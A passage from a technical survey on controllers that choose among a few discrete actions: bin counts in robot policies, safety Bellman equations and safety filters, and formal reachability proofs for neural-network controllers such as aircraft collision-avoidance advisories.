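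Other experiments disagree about the best number of bins. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026), which describes a robot model that also handles images and language, compares 16, 32 and 64 bins and finds the highest success with 32. In *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control*, the number of bins made little difference when a simulated humanoid stood or walked, but 41 bins gave the best average when it ran.

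*Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for fine levels. Its controllers learn from recorded data without practising. Of the five settings between 8 and 256 levels, 256 performed best overall. On one dataset from a simulated running robot, the average return rose from −4 with 8 levels to 467 with 256, although the results varied widely between runs. Controllers that learn from recordings may need finer levels because they have to round the recorded actions, whereas a controller that practises can adapt its behaviour to a coarse set.

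### Robot policies with 512 bins

Large robot models learn from human demonstrations and take camera images and a written instruction as input. Most current models output continuous actions because their designers expect rounding to reduce precision. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* by attaching four kinds of output to the same model. Two produce continuous values and two choose among 512 bins for each coordinate. Within each pair, one predicts the next 24 actions in a single pass, and the other starts from random values and refines them over several passes.

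The table gives the success rates on simulated household tasks, using the best decoding setting for each output:

| Output | Single pass | Several passes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 38.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 bins | 49.2% | 53.9% |

Bins are clearly better than continuous values with a single pass, but with several passes the difference is within the variation between evaluation runs. The single-pass result depends on guidance, a technique that strengthens the actions that the current observation makes more likely. Without guidance, single-pass bins succeeded in only 27.1% of trials.

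The main difficulty was coordination, as with the tracked vehicle, where each track's action is chosen separately. If the robot could go around an obstacle on either side, choosing each coordinate separately at each moment can mix the two routes. Guidance and repeated passes both reduce this mixing.

Earlier comparisons are less favourable to bins. Yi and colleagues cite two. In the first, single-pass bins reached 90.2% and continuous regression reached 95.3%. In the second, 512 bins were worse on one benchmark and better on another.

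This doesn't show that three levels would be enough. Rounding to 512 evenly spaced bins changes a value by at most 0.2% of its limit, while rounding to −1, 0 or 1 can change it by 50%. The robot models also output target positions for the hand rather than forces, and a lower-level controller follows those targets. With three values per coordinate, the hand could aim for only 27 positions relative to its current one. Fast switching between forces can imitate a gentle push, but switching between so few target positions helps much less with placing a cup on a shelf.

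### Smoothness, precision and wear

The *Growing Q-Networks* experiments measured smoothness by the size of the inputs, their change between steps and the strength of rapid oscillations. Seyde and colleagues found that a higher action penalty made the controllers noticeably smoother and reduced the original task reward only slightly. The resulting controllers were at least as smooth as D4PG controllers trained with the higher penalty.

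In the 2021 experiments, Seyde and colleagues penalized Gaussian controllers for large inputs and for abrupt changes in input. The inputs became smoother, but the controllers resisted disturbances only slightly better, and the quadruped scored lower on its original task.

Smoother commands can perform worse. Yi and colleagues measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in the predicted hand movements and divided it by the jerk in the human demonstrations. A ratio of 1 means the robot's commands vary as much as the human's movements. Depending on the data source, the median ratio was between 0.04 and 0.29 for single-pass continuous outputs and between 0.29 and 1.31 for single-pass bins. The continuous outputs smoothed away changes that were part of the demonstrated movement, and they succeeded less often than the bins.

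Precision is also hard to judge from a single number. The average error in predicted hand position was often between 10 and 20 millimetres for both kinds of output, and Yi and colleagues found no consistent relation between this error and task success. Docking has a more concrete standard, which is whether the spacecraft arrives slowly enough.

None of these experiments measured wear. Hamilton and colleagues saw frequent switching in the docking controllers but did not count valve operations or estimate how long a valve would last. A smoothness score is only a rough substitute for measuring wear, since the damage from switching depends on the valve, gearbox or motor.

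Most of the evidence also comes from simulation, where switching carries no penalty unless the designer adds one. Yi and colleagues tested real robots that threw bottles into bins, opened pen caps and turned mugs upright. Discrete outputs with 512 bins again matched or exceeded continuous ones. The coarsest action set they mention on physical hardware is that of Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, which used 11 bins per coordinate. Hamilton's and Seyde's three-valued controllers ran only in simulation, so their effect on real valves, gears and motors has not been measured.

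## Safe sets and safety filters learned with three actions

The return in those experiments is a sum, so good behaviour at most moments can outweigh one crash. But safety depends on the worst moment. Some researchers therefore train a different kind of Q-function, which predicts how close the plant will come to failure.

### The safety Bellman equation

The safety value V appeared earlier with the opposite sign. Here V(s) is the smallest safety margin l the plant will ever have after starting in state s, under the safest control, so states with a positive V are safe. The margin is positive outside the failure set, and for the wall at x = 10 it could be l = 10 − x. The safety Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

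V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state one control step after the controller applies action a in state s. The smallest margin from now on is the lower of the current margin and the smallest margin after the best next action.

Suppose the double integrator is at x = 1, moving towards the wall with velocity 4, and the control step is 0.5 seconds. The table shows where each input leads and where the body would stop if it then braked fully.

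| Input | Next position | Next velocity | Stops at | V of next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.875 | 3.5 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 | −1 |
| 1 | 3.125 | 4.5 | 13.25 | −3.25 |

The largest of the three values is 1 and the current margin is 9, so V is 1. The body is still safe, but only if it brakes now.

For a small plant, a program can store V on a grid of states and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables need 10 billion values. To get past this limit, *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) adapts the equation so that reinforcement learning can approximate its solution.

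With three actions, the Q-network has three outputs, and the maximum over actions is the largest of them. Training works like the DQN update on mountain car, but with a different target.

### Why learning needs a discount

The safety Bellman equation has more than one solution. For instance, if no state has a margin below −5, then V = −100 everywhere also satisfies it, because the smaller of l(s) and −100 is always −100. A program that starts from this guess stays at it.

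Fisac and colleagues add a discount γ, a number slightly below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Each update shrinks the maximum difference between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. Such an update is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates of every state reduce the initial error to 1%. According to Ganai and colleagues, this form can also converge faster than an earlier one that multiplied the next state's value by γ.

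For a transition from s to s′, the training target for the action taken is

y = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), max[Q(s′, −1), Q(s′, 0), Q(s′, 1)] }

However, the discount also changes the computed value. γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the episode ends, only the current margin counts, so a distant collision gets too little weight. For example, at x = 3 and velocity 4, the body can no longer avoid the wall, and the true value is −1. With γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.5 seconds, the discounted value is 1.17, so the state looks safe. With γ = 0.99, it is −0.75, which has the correct sign. Hsu and colleagues found that training became extremely slow when it started with a high γ, so they begin with a lower γ and raise it towards 1.

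El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the distortion by discounting the margins themselves. They multiply a margin t seconds ahead by e^(−λt). This factor is always positive, so it cannot turn a violation into a safe margin. The exact solution is therefore negative at precisely the states that cannot avoid failure. But the values near the boundary can be very close to 0. With λ = 1 per second, a neural network has to distinguish the doomed body at x = 3, which has a value of about −0.03, from the states that can stay safe for ever, which all have a value of 0.

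The paper's program finds the best input by trying every entry in a finite list, which could contain three or more levels. In a test with a Dubins car avoiding a disc, the boundary of the learned safe set closely matched a numerical reference. The paper does not establish whether training with a neural network always converges.

### Reaching a target safely

Hsu and colleagues extend the equation to reach-avoid problems, in which the plant has to reach a target set without entering the failure set first. Let m(s) be positive inside the target set and negative outside it. With the same signs as above, the equation is

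V(s) = min{ l(s), max{ m(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }

A positive value means the controller can reach the target safely. In the discounted version, an episode that ends early counts as a success only if the plant is already in the target. The discount therefore makes the result more cautious, whereas in the avoid-only equation it makes it more optimistic. Hsu and colleagues prove that the exact discounted set lies inside the true set and, under mild conditions, approaches it as γ approaches 1. The proof does not cover errors made by a neural network.

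In the first example, a particle moves upwards at a constant speed, and the input (−1, 0 or 1) controls only its sideways motion. The particle has to reach a box without touching three obstacles or the edges of the area. One program stored a table of values for 81 × 241 positions and three actions, or 58,563 numbers. As γ rose, the computed set grew outwards from the target until it nearly filled the true set. A deep Q-network gave similar sets, with some errors near the boundary.

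They also trained ordinary Q-networks that add up a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for failing. When the penalty was as large as the reward, the resulting set was reasonable, but the particle often passed close to obstacles. A penalty one-tenth as large made learning much slower. When the researchers replaced the obstacles with two thin ones, the ordinary networks failed to steer the particle around them from below, while the reach-avoid network was correct almost everywhere. Both methods used the same three actions, so the difference comes from the objective.

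The second example is the Dubins car confined to a disc of radius 1, but the car must now also reach a smaller disc at the centre. For some states, the network predicted success but its own policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% for a car with a turning radius of 0.6, and 7.9% for a car with a turning radius of 0.75 and a smaller target. The false-failure rates were 5.1% and 2.5% respectively.

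Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network as an untrusted adviser and check its policy by simulation. Their safety filter works as follows:

1. Take the action that the main controller proposes and simulate one control step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the learned policy until it reaches the target or fails.
3. If it reaches the target, apply the proposed action. Otherwise, apply the learned policy's action.

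If the filter starts in a state from which the learned policy succeeds, it always has a safe action. The false-success rate falls to zero if the simulator is accurate. The false-failure rates were then 4.8% and 2.5%. False failures are states from which an ideal controller would succeed but the learned one does not, so simulation cannot remove them.

This check ends when the car reaches the target. If the task is to stay safe indefinitely, a finite simulation is enough only if it ends in a state known to be safe, such as a body at rest or a car driving in a circle clear of all obstacles. Each simulation also covers only one starting state, whereas formal verification of a trained network covers a whole region of starting states.

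Prediction errors were larger on a lunar lander with six state variables and four actions (left engine, right engine, main engine or none). The false-success rate was 20% and the false-failure rate was 4%.

### Two cars in pursuit

Hsu and colleagues also trained a Q-network for a game between two Dubins cars. The attacker tries to reach the central disc, and the defender tries to come within 0.25 units of the attacker first. Each car has three steering inputs, so the network has nine outputs, one for each pair of inputs. For each of the attacker's inputs, the program finds the defender's most damaging reply. It then picks the input with the best value after that reply.

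The researchers simulated the two learned policies against each other from about 11.4 million starting states. The network had a false-success rate of 23.3% and a false-failure rate of 6.7%, measured from the attacker's side.

An attacker that beats the learned defender might still lose to a better one, so the researchers replaced the learned defender with an exhaustive search. Trying all three inputs at each of 50 steps would require 3^50 (about 7 × 10^23) sequences. They therefore divided the 50 steps into ten blocks and had the defender hold one input throughout each block, which left 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. If the most damaging sequence did not settle the game, they ran a second search from where it ended.

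In 33% of the sampled states where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one of these sequences kept the attacker from reaching the target. In one such case, an odd clockwise turn by the defender led to a combination of positions that had rarely occurred in training, and the network's values for it were inaccurate. Simulating one learned policy against another therefore gives much weaker evidence than simulating a single car.

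The search also made errors in the other direction. In 1.2% of the sampled states where the learned defender had stopped the attacker, none of the 59,049 sequences did, though the attacker escaped only narrowly. The learned defender could change its steering at every step, while the searched one had to hold each input for five steps.

### Learning the safe set from images

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn a safety value without direct access to the full state. Their Dubins car drives at 1 metre per second and must avoid a disc of radius 0.5 metres. Every 0.05 seconds, the car selects a turn rate of −1.25, 0 or 1.25 radians per second.

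The controller receives a camera image and the car's heading. A world model compresses each observation into 544 numbers and predicts how they change after each action. This model is a neural network trained on 2,000 recorded drives with random actions. A small classifier learns which compressed states are failures and supplies the margin l. The safety Q-network then trains entirely on drives simulated by the world model, each limited to 25 steps so that fewer prediction errors accumulate.

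For comparison, the researchers trained a second Q-network on the true position, heading and margin. Both networks find the best of the three turn rates by lookup. A grid calculation gave the correct safe set and 250 starting states from which an exact controller avoids the disc.

| | True state | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Starts kept safe, out of 250 | 246 | 240 |
| Unsafe states labelled safe, as a share of all states | 1.1% | 0.3% |
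| Safe states labelled unsafe, as a share of all states | 0.8% | 2.1% |

The image-based network mislabelled fewer unsafe states as safe, but its policy failed from more of the starting states, so labelling and steering need to be tested separately. Both columns use the same action set, so the difference comes from the world model. The action set probably did not cause the four failures with the true state either, since a full turn is already the safest input at almost every instant.

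In another test, the recorded drives contained only straight driving and left turns. The safety network trained on these drives labelled a state as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid the disc. This is too cautious for a car that can turn right, but it does not make the car less safe.

Nakamura and colleagues used continuous actions in their robot-arm tasks. Because continuous actions can't be checked one by one, they trained an actor network alongside the critic. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The safety filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. On a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets, it reduced a poorly trained controller's spills by 63.6%. These tasks show that the safety equation can be used for failures other than collisions and for continuous actions, but they include no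 comparison between three actions and continuous ones.

### Fewer actions for the controller

Restricting the controller to three inputs from the full range can never enlarge the exact safe set, because the maximum in the Bellman equation over those three inputs is never larger than the maximum over the full range.

A small example shows how much of the safe set can disappear. A body in a steady current follows x′ = u − 0.5 and must stay in a corridor from x = 0 to x = w. With the full range of inputs, the constant input u = 0.5 holds the body still anywhere, so every starting position in the corridor is safe, however narrow it is.

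With three values and a control step of 0.1 seconds, the body cannot stand still. In one step, input 1 moves it by +0.05, input 0 by −0.05 and input −1 by −0.15. The body can safely step up if x is at most w − 0.05, and down if x is at least 0.05. These ranges cover the whole corridor only if w is at least 0.1. If w is below 0.05, every step takes the body out of the corridor, so no starting position is safe.

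Between these widths, the safe set has a gap in the middle. For w = 0.08, the body can stay in the corridor by alternating between positions from 0 to 0.03 and positions from 0.05 to 0.08. A body that starts between 0.03 and 0.05, the middle quarter of the corridor, leaves at its first step whichever input the controller chooses.

| Available inputs | Every start is safe if | No start is safe if |
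|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | w > 0 | never |
| −1, 0, 1 | w ≥ 0.1 | w < 0.05 |
| −1, 1 | w ≥ 0.2 | w < 0.15 |

Zero input helps here because it replaces a backward movement of 0.15 with one of 0.05. Adding the level 0.5 would remove the loss. Shortening the control step to 0.01 seconds would reduce every nonzero width in the table by a factor of ten.

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, derive a general limit on the loss for controllers that use only the extremes. Over K steps, the safety value falls by at most

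L_f · L_V · C · K

L_f measures how strongly an input changes the next state, L_V measures how steeply the safety value changes with the state, and C is the largest distance from any permitted input to the nearest extreme. For one input between −1 and 1, C is 1. The same argument works for three levels, where C is 0.5, so the bound halves.

A shorter control step usually reduces the actual loss because fast switching imitates intermediate inputs, and Feng and colleagues prove that the loss disappears for control-affine plants as the step approaches zero. The bound does not show this benefit, because halving the step roughly halves L_f but doubles the number of steps K in a given time. Feng and colleagues' example of a severe loss is a vehicle on a knife-edge mountain ridge, where any extreme input immediately sends it over the side.

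The inclusion also holds only for exact safe sets. A neural network trained with three actions can still label unsafe states as safe, as one did for Hsu's cars. In the corridor, a network that smooths over the narrow gap would make this error.

### Fewer actions for the opponent

Many safety problems include a disturbance d, such as wind or another vehicle, that may act in the most harmful way possible. The safety Bellman equation then becomes

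V(s) = min{ l(s), max over u of min over d of V(f(s, u, d)) }

Removing options from d has the opposite effect to removing options from u. V can only stay the same or rise, because the minimum is taken over fewer disturbances. The computed safe set can then include states from which the real disturbance would force a failure. Hsu's search with held inputs showed this on a small scale by missing some captures that a defender with free timing could achieve.

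If a disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and can change at any moment, it is most harmful at full reverse or full forward, by the same argument as for the safest input. Restricting it to full reverse, zero and full forward therefore leaves the worst case unchanged. For other plants, the most harmful value can lie between these levels.

For example, suppose a cart on a rail carries a flat panel in a steady wind. The controller sets a velocity u between −1 and 1, and an opponent turns the panel to an angle of 90·d degrees, with d also between −1 and 1. The wind pushes the panel sideways only when it stands at a slant, so let

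x′ = u + 1.5·sin(πd)

No starting position in a corridor of width 1 is safe. At d = 0.5, the panel stands at 45 degrees and the wind adds 1.5, so even with u = −1 the cart moves forwards at 0.5 and leaves the corridor within 2 seconds. The wind adds nothing at d = −1, 0 and 1, so a calculation with only these three values would lead to the wrong conclusion that the cart can stay in any corridor for ever with u = 0.

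A shorter control step does not reveal the danger, because every mixture of the three panel positions also gives zero push. The calculation needs finer levels for d or a proven upper limit on the push. A designer can therefore restrict the controller and accept a smaller safe set, but has to justify any restriction on the disturbance separately.

Feng and colleagues guarantee that their method is conservative, but only for problems without an opponent. For two-player games, they compare its results with those of other solvers. In one game, a vehicle tries to avoid a person who can turn faster. In 20,000 simulations of this game, their method wrongly predicted safety 206 times, compared with 1,569 for a grid-based solver. Both players' inputs enter the game's equations linearly, so extreme inputs are a reasonable choice for the opponent.

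### Extreme inputs in training, finer inputs in operation

For each input, Feng and colleagues' program simulates one step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit, with the other inputs held at a baseline, and keeps the limit that leads to the state with the better safety value. On their largest test problem, with 80 state variables and 79 inputs, this takes 158 evaluations, while checking every combination of upper and lower limits would take about 6 × 10^23. A policy network learns to copy the chosen actions, and the value network trains backwards in time from the end of the task.

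Feng and colleagues tested this two-valued method on two simulated vehicles that have to pass each other beside a stranded car. The vehicles succeeded from 99.7% of the tested starting states, compared with 2.5% and 3.5% for two earlier learning methods. The success rate was 82% with a control step of 0.025 seconds, 99.98% with 0.15 seconds and 79% with 0.3 seconds. Short steps reduce the theoretical loss from using only extreme actions, but they also make the two values in each comparison nearly equal, so small network errors can reverse the choice. They also give errors more steps to accumulate.

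A three-valued variant also tries the midpoint of each input's range, which is zero when the limits are symmetric. Feng and colleagues suggest it for tasks such as flying a quadrotor along the centre line of a narrow gate, where a two-valued controller may keep switching between full and minimum thrust. The variant needs three evaluations per input instead of two.

Continuous actions remain common for robot arms. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses the same discounted equation as Fisac and colleagues to train one safety filter for several two-armed robots. An actor network outputs a small change in angle for each joint. If each joint had only three possible actions, two arms with seven joints each would have about 4.8 million combinations, too many for a simple lookup.

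The action set can also differ between training and operation. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses Feng's two-valued method to train a safety value for a full-size car. The two inputs are the rates of change of the steering angle and the drive force. Even at full rate, the steering moves by only about 1.7 degrees per 0.05-second step, so extreme inputs do not turn the wheels abruptly.

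While the car is driving, the filter considers 129 candidate inputs, including the driver's own, the four combinations of extremes and many random ones in between. It keeps those that do not reduce the safety value too quickly and applies the one closest to the driver's command. If none qualifies, a learned recovery policy takes over with extreme inputs. Using intermediate inputs is consistent with two-valued training because, if the safety value is accurate, extreme inputs can keep the car safe from any positive-value state that an intermediate input leads to. Other filters use action masking, which removes unsafe actions from the controller's list before it chooses.

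On a test track, a professional driver tried to leave the marked corridor, with accelerations of up to about 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session.

In simulation, the same filter often failed when it used too high a value for tyre grip. The true friction coefficient was 0.72. The car completed all 30 trials when the filter used that value, but left the corridor in 73% of trials when the filter used 0.92. Training had included an adversarial disturbance, but it was too weak to cover this error.

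## Proving a trained three-output controller safe

Reachability analysis can prove a network safe for a whole region of starting states by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach from that region and checking that the set contains no failure states. If the controller has a single control input with three possible values, the analysis has to follow at most three values from each part of the region.

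### Following cells instead of single states

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into small boxes, called cells. For a safety proof, the analysis marks the cells that contain starting states and then repeats three steps:

1. For each newly marked cell, find which of the three outputs can be the largest somewhere in the cell.
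2. For each of those actions, compute a shape that contains every state the plant can reach from the cell in one control step. A disturbance or an uncertain model makes this shape larger.
3. Mark every cell that overlaps one of these shapes.

If a marked cell overlaps the failure set, the proof fails. The controller may still be safe, because the marked cells can include states that the system never reaches. Repeating the analysis with smaller cells may then prove safety, or a simulation may find a real failure.

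If a round marks no new cells, the analysis has reached a fixed point. No state in the marked cells leads out of them, so the controller is safe forever. There are finitely many cells, so the analysis must reach a fixed point or a failure, as long as leaving the grid counts as a failure. A designer can also stop the analysis after a chosen number of steps, called the horizon, in which case the proof covers only those steps.

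Step 1 is the job of a network verifier. Call the outputs Q₋₁, Q₀ and Q₁. The controller can choose zero somewhere in a cell if some state there satisfies both

Q₀ ≥ Q₋₁ and Q₀ ≥ Q₁

For each of the three actions, the verifier either finds a state in which the controller chooses that action or proves that there is none. This requires comparing the action's output with each of the other two. If the verifier runs out of time, the analysis has to treat the action as possible.

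The comparisons are linear in the outputs, but the outputs are not linear in the state. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If no unit's input changes sign within a cell, the network is linear there and the comparisons are easy to check. Otherwise, the verifier may have to examine both cases for each unit whose input can change sign, and each such unit can double the number of combinations. Most inputs keep one sign in a small cell, so many small queries can take less time than a few large ones.

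When a three-output controller can take only one action in a cell, the control input there is known exactly, whereas a continuous controller's output usually still varies across the cell. Checking whether each of the three actions is possible is not obviously less work than finding the upper and lower bounds that a continuous controller needs.

### One step of the double integrator

Take a cell with x from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0.4 to 0.6, and a control step of 0.5 seconds. Suppose the verifier has ruled out full forward, so the possible actions are 0 and −1. The next state is x + 0.5v + 0.125u and v + 0.5u, which gives one box per action:

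| Action | Next x | Next v | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.075 to 0.375 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.06 |

The total area is 0.12. If we knew only that the output lies between −1 and 0, a single box around all the possible results would run from 0.075 to 0.5 in x and from −0.1 to 0.6 in v. Its area is 0.2975, almost two and a half times as large. It includes all velocities between 0.1 and 0.4, which the three-valued controller cannot produce from this cell.

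Both calculations ignore which states lead to which input. Suppose the controller brakes whenever v exceeds 0.5. If the analysis splits the cell at v = 0.5, the slower half coasts and the faster half brakes, and the two resulting boxes have a total area of only 0.05.

Methods for continuous controllers can also track how the output depends on velocity. Suppose a continuous controller applies u = 2 − 5v in this cell, so its output falls from 0 at the slow edge to −1 at the fast edge. Substituting this into the plant equations gives a next velocity of 1 − 1.5v, between 0.1 and 0.4. The box around the next states then has an area of 0.0675, little more than half the area of the two boxes for the unsplit three-valued cell. The larger area of 0.2975 is therefore due as much to a crude method as to the continuous action set.

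Many current tools preserve the link between the network and the plant. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to treat the two as one calculation from the current state to the next, and to bound it as a whole.

Boxes also add error. The exact set of next states for each action in the table is a slanted parallelogram with an area of 0.04, but the box around it has an area of 0.06. The next step starts from the larger box, so the error builds up. This is called the wrapping effect, and *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) describes it as a difficulty that continuous actions would magnify.

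### Mountain car and aircraft advisories

Julian and Kochenderfer's first test is a mountain car with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and a somewhat stronger engine than Gymnasium's. The network has five hidden layers of 30 units and predicts one Q-value per action. The analysis divides the state space into 341,523 cells. It started with larger cells and split any that could lead back to itself in one step, since it could otherwise never prove that the car leaves that cell. Most splits were at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley and on the part of the slope where the engine only just overcomes gravity.

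The verifier ReluVal found a total of 344,127 possible actions across all cells, 2,604 more than the number of cells. Fewer than 1% of the cells therefore allow more than one action, and in the rest the network adds no uncertainty. ReluVal took 73 seconds on one processor, while an older verifier, Reluplex, took almost 16 hours. Trying 100 random states per cell took 173 seconds and missed one action in one cell, which would invalidate a proof.

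Once the possible actions were known, computing the reachable sets took a few seconds. For this test, the method keeps a separate set of cells for each time step, so it can prove progress as well as safety. It proves that the car reaches the goal from every starting state, even when a disturbance adds or subtracts up to a quarter of the full input at each step. Simulations with the most harmful disturbance suggest that the controller can tolerate almost half of the full input, so part of the difference between the proved and simulated limits comes from the analysis rather than the car. The network seldom, if ever, chooses zero, so in practice this is close to a proof about a two-valued controller.

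The larger test is VerticalCAS, a simplified aircraft collision avoidance system that gives a pilot one of nine advisories every second. An advisory can tell the pilot to climb, descend, avoid climbing, avoid descending, or do nothing in particular. Nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, score the nine options. The analysis ran nine queries on each of 3.65 million cells, or 32.8 million in total, which took Reluplex 175 processor-hours.

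A pilot who follows an advisory may accelerate at any rate within a range, such as a quarter to a third of gravity, so the analysis has to cover a range of accelerations even when the advisory is certain. For pilots who react at once and stay within these ranges, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the two aircraft are never within 100 feet of each other vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies level. It covers every altitude difference and climb rate on the grid 40 seconds before the loss of separation, provided no advisory is active then.

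The proof fails if pilots may accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity. It also fails if they may react up to three seconds late, because a pilot can then still be following an old advisory when the system reverses it. Forbidding the system from reversing an advisory's direction more than once restored the guarantee for the three-second delay.

Related systems have been harder to prove safe, even though a short list of outputs makes a controller easier to check. ACAS Xu is a member of the same family for unmanned aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gave the first sound guarantees for its whole neural-network loop but could not complete a proof of safety. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title by working backwards from unsafe states. In earlier simulations with limited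 sensing and control errors, the estimated probability of a near collision was about one in 10,000.

### Proofs without a time limit

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) describes reachable sets with polyhedra whose faces point in directions chosen in advance, which is less wasteful than using a fixed grid. For each action and direction, an optimiser finds how far the next state can extend in that direction, and these distances determine where the faces of the new polyhedron lie.

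For each action, the optimiser searches only over states in which the network chooses it. Linear comparisons between outputs encode this choice, as before, and each ReLU unit adds a variable that is 0 or 1. These constraints split any polyhedron crossed by a decision boundary into the correct parts, without a separate search for small cells. The proof is complete when every new polyhedron lies inside earlier ones and none touches the failure set.

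The result depends heavily on the choice of directions. In the cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. Rectangles record the two positions separately but not the gap between them, so the analysis reports a possible crash. Octagons record the gap, but they also record both positions, which keep growing, so the analysis never reaches a fixed point. Bacci and colleagues chose directions that record the gap and the speeds but not the absolute position, so the analysis could finish.

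The method accepts any finite number of actions, but all three benchmarks have two. The researchers trained several controllers for each benchmark and allowed 300 seconds per proof. The times are averages over the successful proofs.

| Benchmark | Actions | Proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Hit, do nothing | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | Brake, accelerate | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
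| Cruise control, noisy sensors | Brake, accelerate | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s step | Left, right | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s step | Left, right | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Each success means that the controller never fails from any state in the starting region, however long it runs. In the cart-pole task, the pole never tilts by more than 12 degrees, although the cart may travel any distance. The remaining controllers could be unsafe, or the analysis could have been too coarse or too slow to prove them safe. With noisy sensors, one polyhedron can lead to several actions even away from a decision boundary, because the network may receive a slightly different state from the true one.

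Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method. It analyzed the network alone to compute the range of observations in which each action was possible, then passed these ranges to the plant analysis. It failed for every controller. The proofs therefore had to track the states in which the network chose each output, because having a finite set of outputs was not enough.

### Bounds on the probability of failure

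Some controllers cannot be guaranteed safe because an actuator sometimes malfunctions. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) compute an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. Their program splits each box of states into pieces until the network chooses a single action throughout each piece or the pieces reach a minimum size. It then follows every possible outcome of that action.

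In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice instead of once. Suppose braking once leads to a box with no risk, and braking twice leads to a box that overlaps the failure set. The bound for the current box is then 0.8·0 + 0.2·1 = 0.2. If different parts of a box have different bounds, the whole box gets the largest. Splitting risky starting boxes can lower the bound for their safe parts, because those parts no longer share the largest bound.

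The benchmarks were a pendulum and a cart-pole, both pushed left or right. Analyzing a seven-step horizon took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart-pole, and the pendulum model grew to about 225,000 boxes. Parts of the pendulum's starting region had a bound of zero, so failure from there is impossible within seven steps. This horizon is short, since seven steps of the cart-pole last 0.14 seconds at a control step of 0.02 seconds.

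Bacci's thesis includes a pendulum problem with three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. The controller chooses among them at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Splitting a box of states cannot reduce it to one action, because all three may have a positive probability at every point. The program instead splits boxes until each action's probability varies by at most 0.5 within a box. In 71 minutes, it proved that the probability of failure within six steps is at most 0.057. The analysis for seven steps exceeded the three-hour limit.

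### How far continuous outputs have come

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early methods for closed loops often produced large over-approximation errors. Controllers that are easier to analyse and tools that track the link between state and input more closely have since reduced these errors.

*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) changes the controller so that the verifier doesn't have to approximate a network. Its tool, LinCon, divides the state space into regions and trains a network to supply a linear formula for each, like u = 2 − 5v in the example above. The verifier then uses these formulas directly.

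LinCon verified a cart-pole in 151 seconds, and 15 steps of a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 1,054 seconds. Polar and Verisig 2.0, two tools that analyse ordinary networks, failed on both plants and completed only two steps of the quadrotor within two hours. On smaller problems, LinCon was up to 438 times as fast as Verisig 2.0. The tools analysed different controllers, so these ratios reflect the benefit of training a different kind of controller as well as the speed of the analysis.

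Tian and colleagues also counted the regions that each kind of controller needed to reach a set level of performance:

| Plant | Linear formula per region | Constant input per region |
|---|---|---|
| Small benchmark with two state variables (B2) | 4 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 412 |

For the quadrotor, one linear formula was enough for the whole state space, and replacing it with constant inputs made the controller far more complicated. Those inputs could take any value, so the comparison did not test a three-level controller. But a three-level controller also holds its input constant across each region, so it could hardly use fewer regions on the same kind of grid.

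The tools for ordinary networks have also improved. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them on 12 benchmarks. On a 12-variable quadrotor with continuous inputs, CORA verified 50 control steps in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 3,466 seconds and split the starting region into 1,024 parts. The training method can affect verification time even more than the choice of tool. On a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller from standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

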